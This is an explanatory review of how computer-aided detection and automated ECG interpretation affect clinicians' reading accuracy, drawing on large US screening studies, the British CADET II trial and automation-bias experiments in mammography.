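# Radiologists' and Cardiologists' Reading Skill Under Computer Assistance: Mammography and ECG Evidence

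## How mammograms and ECGs are read, and what unaided skill means

Mammograms and electrocardiograms (ECGs) are the two medical tests that people have read with computer assistance the longest. A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, which a radiologist searches for signs of cancer. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which shows abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and many other problems. ECG machines have printed diagnostic statements with the tracing since the 1970s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms in 1998. In both tests, a person has usually made the final decision. How well that person reads when the computer is wrong or switched off is a separate question from how well the two perform together. "Unaided performance" means the accuracy of a reader who sees no computer output.

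### The mammogram and the decision to recall

Screening programmes offer mammograms to women without symptoms to find cancers while they are small. A radiographer compresses each breast and takes two views, one from above and one angled from the side. Two views are needed because overlapping tissue in a single flat image can hide a lesion or create the appearance of one, as Gommers (2026) explains in the Dutch thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. The radiologist looks for masses, distortions in the pattern of the tissue, asymmetries between the breasts and clusters of tiny calcium deposits (calcifications). Earlier mammograms help a good deal because a finding that has not changed over the years is less worrying than a new one. False alarms are most common at a woman's first screening, when there are no earlier images for comparison.

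The programme then either waits until the woman's next screening round or calls her back for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Calling her back is known as a recall, and most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

In the United States, one radiologist usually decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. Most European countries and Australia use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and resolve disagreements through discussion or a third reader (arbitration). In the Netherlands, if the two radiologists disagree, one of them looks again and may bring in a third. Norway holds a consensus meeting whenever one or both readers want a recall. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, a study of double reading, cites evidence that two readers recall more women than one reader does if nobody reviews their decisions,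 but fewer if somebody does.

The two readers do not always work blind to each other. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, readers who do not know their colleague's opinion recall more women and find more cancers than readers who do. So another opinion can sway a radiologist even when no software is involved. Double reading also makes individual skill harder to judge, because the programme's results reflect both readers' work. One radiologist could get worse for some time while a skilled colleague kept the totals steady.

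### The ECG and its many readers

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to record twelve "leads", six from the limbs and six from the chest, as *Improved delineation model of a standard 12-lead electrocardiogram* describes. Each lead is a graph of voltage against time that shows the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. Every heartbeat appears as a small bump when the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a tall spike when the lower chambers activate (the QRS complex) and a rounded wave when the lower chambers recover (the T wave).

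*Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual order for reading an ECG. The reader first checks the patient's identity, the calibration and any interference in the signal. The reader then assesses the heart rate, the rhythm, the overall direction of the electrical impulse, the lengths of the intervals and the shape of the ST segment (the stretch between the spike and the recovery wave), and finally compares the tracing with earlier ones. A computer can do the steps that are measurements, such as checking whether the interval from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex is within the normal 120 to 200 milliseconds. Other steps require judgement. A newly raised ST segment in two neighbouring leads is the typical sign of a heart attack that needs immediate treatment, but inflammation of the sac around the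 heart also raises the segment, usually across most of the leads.

Radiologists read mammograms, but ECG readers include doctors, nurses, paramedics and specially trained cardiac physiologists, according to the eye-movement study *Using simultaneous scanpath visualization*. Cardiologists are the most accurate, according to *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, but hospitals and ambulance services expect the others to be competent too. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* notes that the clinician who checks the automatic reading often has limited ECG experience. ECG readers therefore vary widely in skill, and a finding about junior doctors may not apply to cardiologists.

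The computer ECG report, the set of diagnostic statements that the machine prints, is a first draft that a physician accepts or edits. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the wording of 31% of the reports examined. The other 69% are harder to interpret, because the physician may have read the tracing and agreed with the report, or may have barely looked.

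### Counting a reader's errors

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. A radiologist reads all the mammograms with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, so this reader finds 51 cancers and misses 9. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. Of the 9,940 women without cancer, the reader clears about 9,145 and recalls about 795. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who are recalled, which here is about 846 women, or 8.5%. About one in seventeen of the recalled women has cancer.

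These figures are close to those from American practice. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, which covers 2003 to 2009, reported sensitivity of 85 to 87% and specificity of 91 to 92%. Dutch practice is quite different. Gommers reports that radiologists there recalled only 2.3% of women in 2024, and that about one in three of the women recalled had cancer.

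If two such radiologists double-read the mammograms with entirely independent errors, and the programme recalled any woman either of them flagged, they would find 59 of the 60 cancers. They would also recall more than 1,500 healthy women, which is why programmes add arbitration. Real pairs find fewer extra cancers than this, because a faint tumour is hard for both readers to see.

Any of the nine missed cancers that are found before the next screening is due are called interval cancers. Researchers need to count these to calculate sensitivity, so they wait, usually one or two years, and then look up the women in a cancer registry. With a two-year follow-up, more cancers count as misses than with a one-year follow-up, including some that were not visible on the day of screening. Gommers cites reviews in which experts re-examined the earlier images and judged that the reader had truly missed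 something in only 14 to 35% of interval cancers. At that rate, the radiologist in the example truly missed perhaps one to three of the nine. The rest were invisible or showed only minimal signs, and greater skill would not have caught many of them.

No single sensitivity describes how well someone reads ECGs, because a reader may have to answer dozens of questions about one tracing. The same reader may be excellent at spotting an irregular rhythm and poor at spotting an old heart attack. The reference standard is also often weaker than the biopsy used in mammography, because many ECG studies compare the reader with a panel of experts.

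### Skill and threshold

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how cautious a reader is and how well the reader can tell diseased from healthy patients. Signal detection theory, which came into medical imaging from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each mammogram raises some degree of suspicion in the reader. Images with cancer tend to raise more suspicion than images without it, but the two groups overlap. The reader recalls every woman whose image raises suspicion above a certain level, called the decision threshold. A reader who lowers the threshold catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women.

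The distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the reader can tell cancer from normal. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of radiologists' first impressions, gives the usual formulas for d′ and for the criterion C, which describes where the threshold lies:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

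C = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. A positive C means the reader leans towards calling images normal. Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which can be confused with the medical term. The radiologist in the example has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 8%, so d′ is 1.04 + 1.41, or about 2.44, and C is about 0.18.

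The table shows how the results for the same 10,000 women change if this radiologist moves the threshold or instead loses some skill.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False recalls | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 85% | 92% | 51 | 795 | 2.44 |
| Same skill, lower threshold | 90% | 87.7% | 54 | about 1,220 | 2.44 |
| Same skill, higher threshold | 80% | 94.5% | 48 | about 545 | 2.44 |
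| Less skill | 80% | 92% | 48 | 795 | 2.25 |

The last two readers each find 48 cancers. A study that counted only cancers would report the same decline in both, even though one of them discriminates as well as before and has only become more reluctant to recall. Overall accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction. When a reader raises the threshold so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the share of all women classified correctly rises from about 88% to about 94%, because healthy women are so numerous. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers became more accurate as a session went on, which could reflect either better discrimination or only a growing reluctance to recall.

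Thresholds can differ widely between countries. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for Danish first readers. That sensitivity is much lower than the 85% in the example, but the Danish figures give a d′ of about 2.36, nearly the same as in the example. The comparison is rough because the Danish follow-up lasted two years, but it suggests that most of the gap in sensitivity comes from policy and caution rather than reading skill.

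Researchers often avoid choosing one threshold by asking readers to rate their suspicion on a scale. They then plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. A d′ of 2.44 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96 if the ratings for both groups of images follow bell curves of equal width. Real ratings may not fit that assumption, so d′ is a useful but approximate summary of a reader's skill. A radiologist with a high AUC can still make poor recall decisions if their threshold is badly set. The FDA asks manufacturers for sensitivity and specificity as well as an ROC measure, and its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends basing sensitivity and specificity on an explicit decision to recall or not.

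### How software enters the reading

When software is used as a second reader, the radiologist reads the mammogram first, then sees the computer's output and may revise the decision. In concurrent use, the output is available from the start. Computer ECG reports work this way by default because they are printed with the tracing. Second-reader use includes a complete unaided reading of every case, as long as the radiologist does the first reading properly rather than waiting for the computer's marks.

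Other arrangements change who reads the mammograms. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed how programmes have combined software with double reading. In one arrangement, the software replaces one of the two radiologists, and a human arbitrator usually settles disagreements. A simpler version has no arbitrator and recalls any woman whom either the software or the radiologist flags.

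In triage, the software's score determines how many people read an image. The software may clear the least suspicious mammograms with no human reading, or automatically recall women with the most suspicious ones. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, two radiologists read each mammogram with the top score of 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest. The software also showed radiologists its marks on mammograms scoring 8 or above, so the trial combined triage with concurrent use.

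These choices affect practice differently. When software acts as the second reader, the radiologist may still read every image without help. Under triage, the radiologist may read fewer images and a different mix of them. The mix matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A radiologist who knows which triage group an image came from also knows part of the software's assessment before looking at the image.

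The older kind of software, computer-aided detection (CAD), searched for features that engineers had defined in advance, such as the look of a calcification cluster. It spread quickly in the United States after Medicare began to pay extra for it in 2002. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that CAD makes one to two false prompts, or marks on harmless spots, per case. In the example above, that means at least 10,000 false prompts for 60 cancers, so a radiologist would almost always be right to dismiss a prompt. Newer deep-learning software learns its own patterns from large collections of images, and it usually gives a score to each mark and to the whole examination. Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, ran one product of each kind on the same 245 mammograms. The older one made 0.92 false marks per image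 and the newer one 0.29. The set included only three cancers, too few to show which kind finds more. But fewer false marks give a reader more reason to trust both a mark and its absence, so evidence about how readers treated CAD may not apply to deep-learning software.

### Three kinds of performance, and the trainee

A claim that software "improves" or "erodes" reading can refer to several things. The easiest to measure is performance with the aid. Researchers can measure it from records of routine practice, compare it with ordinary reading in randomised screening trials, or run laboratory studies in which the same people read the same cases with and without the software. For concurrent use, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two sessions so that readers forget the cases. A good result shows that reader and software do well together on a mix of cases where the software is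 mostly right.

To measure how readers perform when the software errs, researchers need cases in which it is known to have been wrong. Routine screening supplies few. If software missed one cancer in ten, the example would contain six such cases among 10,000 women, and researchers would have to wait for the cancers to surface and rely on the clinic having kept the software's output. Experiments avoid this wait by selecting cases the software got wrong or by planting false advice. They also need a group that reads the same cases without advice, because a cancer that the software misses may be hard for everyone. Only the difference between the two groups shows automation bias, in which readers follow the computer's suggestion, or its lack of one, when their own judgement would have been right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) separates errors of omission, where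 a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement.

Performance without the aid after long use is what people usually mean by deskilling, and it is the hardest to measure. The unaided session of a laboratory study shows how well readers do today, but not how well they did before they had the software or would have done had they never used it. To learn that, a researcher needs an earlier measurement of the same people or a comparable group who worked without the software. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025) cites an observational study in which experienced colonoscopists seemed to find fewer polyps without AI after they had been using it routinely. A change in the patients or in the threshold could also explain that result. Mammography allows some comparisons of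 this kind, since many radiologists learned to read before they had software, and regular test sets could track their performance. Such comparisons are mostly no longer possible for ECGs, because most doctors now working began their careers after computer-printed reports were introduced.

These comparisons don't quite cover trainees. Someone who has always learned with the computer's answer on the screen may never acquire the skill. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary that borrows its terms from an article in *Nature Medicine*, calls this never-skilling, and uses mis-skilling for the habit of reasoning wrongly after accepting the software's mistakes. A before-and-after study would show no loss in a trainee who never had the skill. The test has to compare trainees who learned with the software to trainees who learned without it, on new cases and with the software off for both groups. Scores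 during training could mislead because, as Greengrass notes, the effort that slows a learner down can also make the learning last.

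## Screening results after computer-aided detection entered routine use

Radiologists were using CAD on most American screening mammograms within ten years of its approval. Later, large studies of ordinary clinics did not find the benefit expected from earlier studies.

### How CAD spread

Promising results on selected sets of mammograms led to CAD's approval in 1998. In 2001 radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, a 2015 study led by the radiologist Constance Lehman. Congress voted that year to make Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, pay extra for CAD starting in 2002. By 2008 radiologists used CAD on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Use also rose in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally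 funded network that links mammography records to cancer registries. The share of its screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) quotes Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center on why CAD was so popular, and none of the reasons depends on CAD finding more cancers. Payment was one reason, since Medicare paid $16.50 per examination in 2008, but manufacturers also built CAD into the digital machines that clinics were already buying. Berry thought that the marks reassured readers, perhaps wrongly, and might help a radiologist defend a malpractice suit.

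### Why early studies promised more

Some of the early research tested the software more than the people using it. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that other readers had passed as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before the women's cancer diagnoses. In 177, the reviewers wanted further tests on an area that exactly matched the later cancer. The researchers ran CAD on these missed cancers and projected how much it could raise sensitivity. But a correct mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it, and in a clinic radiologists see correct marks among a great many false ones.

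Other studies involved radiologists at work. Freer and Ulissey (2001) followed 12,860 patients at a community breast centre. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at CAD's marks and recorded another. Cancer detection rose by 19.5%, and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. *Screening mammograms* (2006) used the same sequence on 21,349 mammograms and found a smaller gain. Radiologists found 105 cancers by themselves and eight more after seeing the marks.

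This design can hardly show harm, because the number of cancers found cannot fall if radiologists use the marks only to add recalls. Radiologists who know that CAD is coming may also search less carefully the first time, which would lower the baseline. A second look might find more cancers even without the marks. The measured gain therefore depends considerably on method, which is the subject of a meta-analysis by Levman (2013).

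*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) shows a different weakness of test sets. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women who later developed interval cancers. With CAD, they caught the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. These figures give a d′ of about 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists found more cancers almost entirely by lowering their decision threshold. This may be because CAD had marked something on 73 of the 89 normal cases.

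### Clinics before and after adoption

The first large study of ordinary practice came out in 2007, and Imaging Technology News (2007) reported on the controversy it caused. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during those years, so the team could compare them before and after the change, and also with the 36 that never used it.

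After the seven facilities adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the rise. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before, 4.20 after), but the share that were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk duct, rose from 28% to 37%. CAD is good at marking calcifications, which are often a sign of DCIS. Some DCIS never becomes dangerous, so finding more of it may not save many lives.

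Fenton's team also reported lower overall accuracy with CAD, with an AUC of 0.871 against 0.919 without it. However, the before-and-after figures from the seven facilities give a d′ of 2.15 before CAD and 2.13 after, which suggests that radiologists there recalled women more readily but were no worse at telling cancer from normal. The AUC comparison also includes the 36 other facilities and uses finer grades of suspicion. The team adjusted for many differences between clinics, but unmeasured differences could still explain some of the gap.

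Critics objected that radiologists need time to get used to CAD. Fenton's team had already left out the first three months of use at each facility in one analysis, and the results stayed much the same. The team's larger follow-up, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states. Of the 90 facilities, 25 adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. According to NEJM Clinician, 1,013 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the estimate of sensitivity was much more precise than in the first study.

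Sensitivity did not change. After adjustment, the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 1.06 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.33). For invasive cancer alone, the odds ratio was 0.96. Invasive tumours found with CAD were no smaller and no earlier in stage than those found without it. Specificity fell again, from 91.9% to 91.4%, a much smaller drop than in the first study.

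Lehman's team studied digital mammograms, which had replaced film, and compared 495,818 readings with CAD to 129,807 without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way, though slightly more of them were DCIS with CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, which answers fairly well the objection that radiologists needed time to learn to use it.

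Specificity fell by three points in the first study, by half a point in the second, and not at all in the third. Radiologists may have learned to ignore most of the marks, or the software may have improved. The studies also differ in design, so the trend is only suggestive.

The table puts the main comparisons side by side. The d′ values are calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

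| Readings compared | Sensitivity without / with CAD | Specificity without / with CAD | d′ without / with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after adoption, 1998–2002 | 80.4% / 84.0% | 90.2% / 87.2% | 2.15 / 2.13 |
| All 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% / 85.3% | 91.4% / 91.6% | 2.51 / 2.43 |
| The 107 of them who read both ways | 89.6% / 83.3% | 89.6% / 90.7% | 2.52 / 2.29 |

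### The 107 radiologists who read both ways

The last row of the table shows the most worrying result in these records. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD, 82 never did and 107 used it for some readings. Those 107 read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without it, and half of them used it for at least 93% of their readings. They caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without. When Lehman's team compared each radiologist's aided readings with the same person's unaided ones, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

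A change in recall threshold explains little of this gap. The radiologists were slightly more reluctant to recall women when reading with CAD, but at their unaided level of skill, that much extra caution would have lowered sensitivity by only about one percentage point, not the six points observed.

In Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Lehman suggested that radiologists may depend too much on CAD and ignore suspicious spots it has not marked, which would be automation bias. An earlier experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues makes this plausible. In it, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion without calcifications abnormal when CAD had not marked it. Lehman's analysis could not confirm the idea because it did not include CAD's marks, which are needed to tell whether CAD had marked the cancers that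 radiologists missed.

Differences between clinics are another possible explanation. These radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without it, so comparing their readings also means comparing the sites. The analysis adjusted for the woman's age, her race or ethnicity and the time since her last mammogram, but not for the site or the year. Across the whole study, 24% of the examinations without CAD came two years after the previous one, compared with 14% of those with CAD. Tumours are easier to see after a longer gap because they have had more time to grow. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% when the last mammogram was 9 to 15 months old and 88% when it was 21 to 27 months old. Adjusting for the gap should remove most of this problem, but it doesn't account for clinics where a colleague often gave a second opinion, or where staff saved CAD for the more difficult mammograms,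 a possibility that Lehman's team raise.

The result may also be due to chance. If cancer was as common in the 45,990 unaided readings as in the study's unaided readings generally, they included about 226 cancers, of which the radiologists missed 23 or 24. With the sensitivity they had when using CAD, they would have missed about 38, so the result depends on about 14 cancers. The confidence interval nearly reaches 1, and this was one of many comparisons. The researchers advise caution, and they seem to have become more cautious before publication. In their manuscript they concluded that CAD "may result in missed cancers", but they left that phrase out of the published abstract.

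Chance and differences between sites could together account for a gap of this size. Reliance on the marks could also have contributed, but separating its effect from the others takes an experiment.

The same figures suggest that regular CAD use did not badly damage the radiologists' ability to read without it. Most of the 107 were regular CAD users, and when they read without it they caught 89.6% of cancers, compared with 87.3% for all unaided readings in the study. Their specificity was a little lower, but their d′ was about the same.

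This evidence is useful but limited. Clinics were still adopting CAD during the study, so some of the unaided readings may date from before the radiologist ever used it. The radiologists also kept some practice at reading alone because they alternated between reading with and without CAD. Those who used CAD for every mammogram might have lost more skill, but they had no unaided readings to examine. Anyone who used CAD as a second reader, as its designers intended, still practised reading alone on every case, so one would expect little loss of skill.

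### Why the British trial was kinder to CAD

A large British trial, CADET II, supported a more favourable conclusion. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues reported it in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). They tested whether one reader with CAD could replace the two readers that British screening normally uses. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, one reader with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28.

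Nearly all the evidence comes from the third group, because the other two contained only 12 and 8 cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). In the third group, different readers assessed the same women's mammograms by double reading and by single reading with CAD, which removes the differences between patients and clinics that complicate the American studies. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for single reading with CAD.

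The trial had no group in which one person read without CAD, so these figures do not show that CAD improved anyone's reading. AuntMinnie reports that double reading finds 4 to 14% more cancers than single reading. At those rates, one unaided reader would have found between 175 and 191 of the cancers. CAD might then have added 7 to 23 cancers, or none if these readers were unusually good.

The readers in the British trial may well have been skilled. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) reports that the trial gave staff four days of CAD training, including practice on a bank of old films, and puts the average reader's workload in England and Wales at 5,800 cases a year. At the American facilities that adopted CAD in Fenton's first study, radiologists who read 2,000 or fewer mammograms a year handled about half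 of the total. In ecancer's *Study shows that computer-aided detection has a role to play*, an outside expert warned that the British result applied only to people who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, and that less experienced readers would probably recall more women.

The software probably explains less, because CADET II used a later version of ImageChecker, the product that all seven adopting facilities had used in Fenton's first study.

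The reported sensitivities of about 87% are also too high. Both methods detected 170 cancers, double reading alone caught another 29, and the single reader with CAD alone caught another 28. These add up to the full 227, so the total excludes any cancer that both methods missed. Adding the interval cancers would lower both figures by about the same amount, so the comparison between the methods would still be valid.

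Recall rates favoured double reading for a reason unrelated to skill. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers decided the case, according to NEJM Clinician. The single reader with CAD had no such check, and Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should add one.

One American comparison also found higher sensitivity with CAD, but mostly because the CAD group had fewer known cancers to miss. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, reports a sensitivity of 90.4% for a single reader with CAD and 81.4% for the first of two readers without it. Their detection rates were nearly the same, at 4.20 and 4.12 cancers per 1,000 women. These figures imply about 4.6 known cancers per 1,000 women in the CAD group and 5.1 in the group without CAD.

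### False prompts for each cancer

CAD marks most cancers but also makes many false marks, which helps to explain why it added so little. Group Health Research Institute estimates around three false marks per examination. If 1,000 women are screened and five have cancer, CAD makes about 3,000 false marks. In CADET II, it marked the cancer in 80% of cases, which would be four of these five. The radiologist would therefore see about 750 false marks for every cancer that CAD marks correctly.

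Even that overstates CAD's benefit, since radiologists would find most of those four cancers without it. The number of false marks a radiologist must review for each extra cancer is a more useful measure. Lehman's team calculated it from the most optimistic estimate, that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, which would mean one extra cancer and 2,000 to 4,000 false marks per 1,000 women. The eight extra cancers among 21,349 examinations in *Screening mammograms* suggest a worse ratio, with one extra cancer per 2,700 examinations or so. At three false marks per examination, that is about 8,000 false marks for each extra cancer. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would dismiss about 6,000 false marks annually and find one extra cancer about every 16 months.

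A reader in that position soon learns to dismiss marks, and will sometimes dismiss a correct one. AuntMinnie's *Mammography CAD recalls baffle CADET II researchers* (2009) reports that Gilbert's team saw this when they reviewed the cancers in CADET II. CAD had correctly marked 68% of the 29 cancers that only the double readers recalled, so the single reader had failed to recall about 20 correctly marked cancers. The researchers compared the size, appearance and visibility of the tumours but could not find why readers accepted some marks and rejected others.

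The same figures provide slight evidence about reliance on CAD. If it marked 80% of the 227 cancers, it left about 45 unmarked. The single reader missed roughly nine of these, or one in five, compared with one in nine of the marked cancers. Unmarked cancers might be harder to see, but the double readers, who had no CAD, missed only four or five of them. The absence of a mark may have reassured the single reader, but the difference might also arise because two readers catch more cancers than one, and the numbers are very small. The reader with CAD still caught most of the unmarked cancers, which Gilbert found "quite reassuring".

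### Payment and use after the evidence came in

Britain did not adopt CAD as a replacement for the second reader. Guerriero and colleagues calculated that the switch would cost an extra £227 per 1,000 women in the largest screening units and £590 in the smallest. CAD would save reading time, but the equipment and additional recalls would cost more than that time was worth.

CAD was already in routine use in the United States when the large studies appeared. By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 per examination, less than half its 2008 rate, but many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman's team put the total at over $400 million a year. Commenting on their study in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton (2015) called on Congress to end that coverage and urged society not to invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies have shown that it works in practice.

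Radiologists kept using CAD in the years that followed, and *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) described it as widespread. *Current Available Computer-Aided Detection Catches Cancer but Requires a Human Operator* covers 24 women with breast cancer whose mammograms went through CAD at one institution in 2019 and 2020. The software made about five marks per patient, and the radiologists found all the cancers.

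## Experiments in which the computer gives mammogram readers wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by choosing the software's output in advance, making it right for some mammograms and wrong for others, and comparing the aided readings with unaided readings of the same images. Some experiments omit the unaided readings and only compare accuracy under right and wrong advice. That difference overstates the harm from wrong advice because it includes the benefit of right advice. If a radiologist gets 60% of cases right alone, 80% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice, the difference is 50 percentage points, but the wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 30.

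A false mark may lead to an error of commission, but it at least gives the reader something to check. An error of omission may follow when the software leaves a cancer unmarked, since the image then looks like the many healthy ones it also left unmarked.

### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

The early experiments grew out of a British trial in which Paul Taylor of University College London and colleagues had 50 people read 180 cases with and without CAD. On average, CAD made no significant difference. It missed only about 15 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how people behave when it fails. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore gave 20 of the same readers a new set of 60 cases, in which CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004).

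These readers, who used CAD, recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%. The difference between the two groups was largest for cases in which CAD had placed no marks on the image.

| CAD's output on the cancer | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
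|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The team could not assign readers at random, because it planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped, so they may have been more cautious or less skilled to begin with. That could account for perhaps 9 of the 25 points in the bottom row. Six cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, but leaving them out hardly changed the gap on unmarked cancers (33% with CAD and 54% without).

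Readers with CAD also cleared more of the healthy women whose images had no marks, 94% against 88%. The absence of marks therefore seems to have raised their threshold for recalling a woman. At the unaided readers' level of discrimination (a d′ of about 1.07), the higher threshold alone would have lowered the recall of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. The rest of the fall, to 21%, reflects poorer discrimination, although nine cancers are too few to separate the two effects precisely.

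Readers had reason to find the absence of CAD marks reassuring. In each set of 60 cases in Taylor's trial, CAD had left unmarked only one or two cancers and 6 to 11 healthy cases. The new set had nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, and nobody had told the readers that CAD would do worse. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before. Some readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks. Others may have noticed the cancer and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Recall decisions alone cannot separate these explanations.

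*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) avoided comparing different groups of readers by going back to the paper forms from Taylor's trial, in which each person had read every case with and without CAD. It looked at 82 signs of cancer in the 45 less obvious cases. With CAD, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a sign suspicious if CAD had marked it correctly, and 3.7 points less likely if it had not. The two effects almost cancelled out, which explains why the trial had found no average difference.

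This effect of missing marks is much smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 experiment, and probably closer to the true effect for CAD, because the comparison is within the same readers and the cases weren't chosen to include many software failures. Another CAD experiment found an effect between these two. According to Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, doctors found 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, while their results on marked cancers hardly changed. The problem remains with newer software. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a small 2026 eye-tracking experiment that found a large drop in performance on cancers the AI had missed.

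False marks, which were most of the marks CAD made, also influenced readers. In the 2008 analysis, readers were 4.9 points more likely to call a harmless area suspicious when they could see CAD's mark on it. Correct marks raised suspicion of real cancers by 2.8 points in the same comparison.

### Readers whom CAD helped and hindered

CAD can also affect readers differently even when its average effect is near zero. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) scored each of Taylor's 50 readers by subtracting their false positive rate from their sensitivity, both measured without CAD. They scored each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They used regression to estimate how CAD changed the chance of recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

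With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers gained 1.6 percentage points in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 difficult ones. CAD had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

The loss among the six best readers calls for some caution because the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and the loss comes from fewer than 90 pairs of readings. People who score highest once have usually had some luck, so they tend to score lower the next time, with or without CAD. On the difficult cancers, these six fell from 40% to about 26%, close to the other readers' unaided 29%. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck explains the result, because a reader's overall score was only weakly related to sensitivity.

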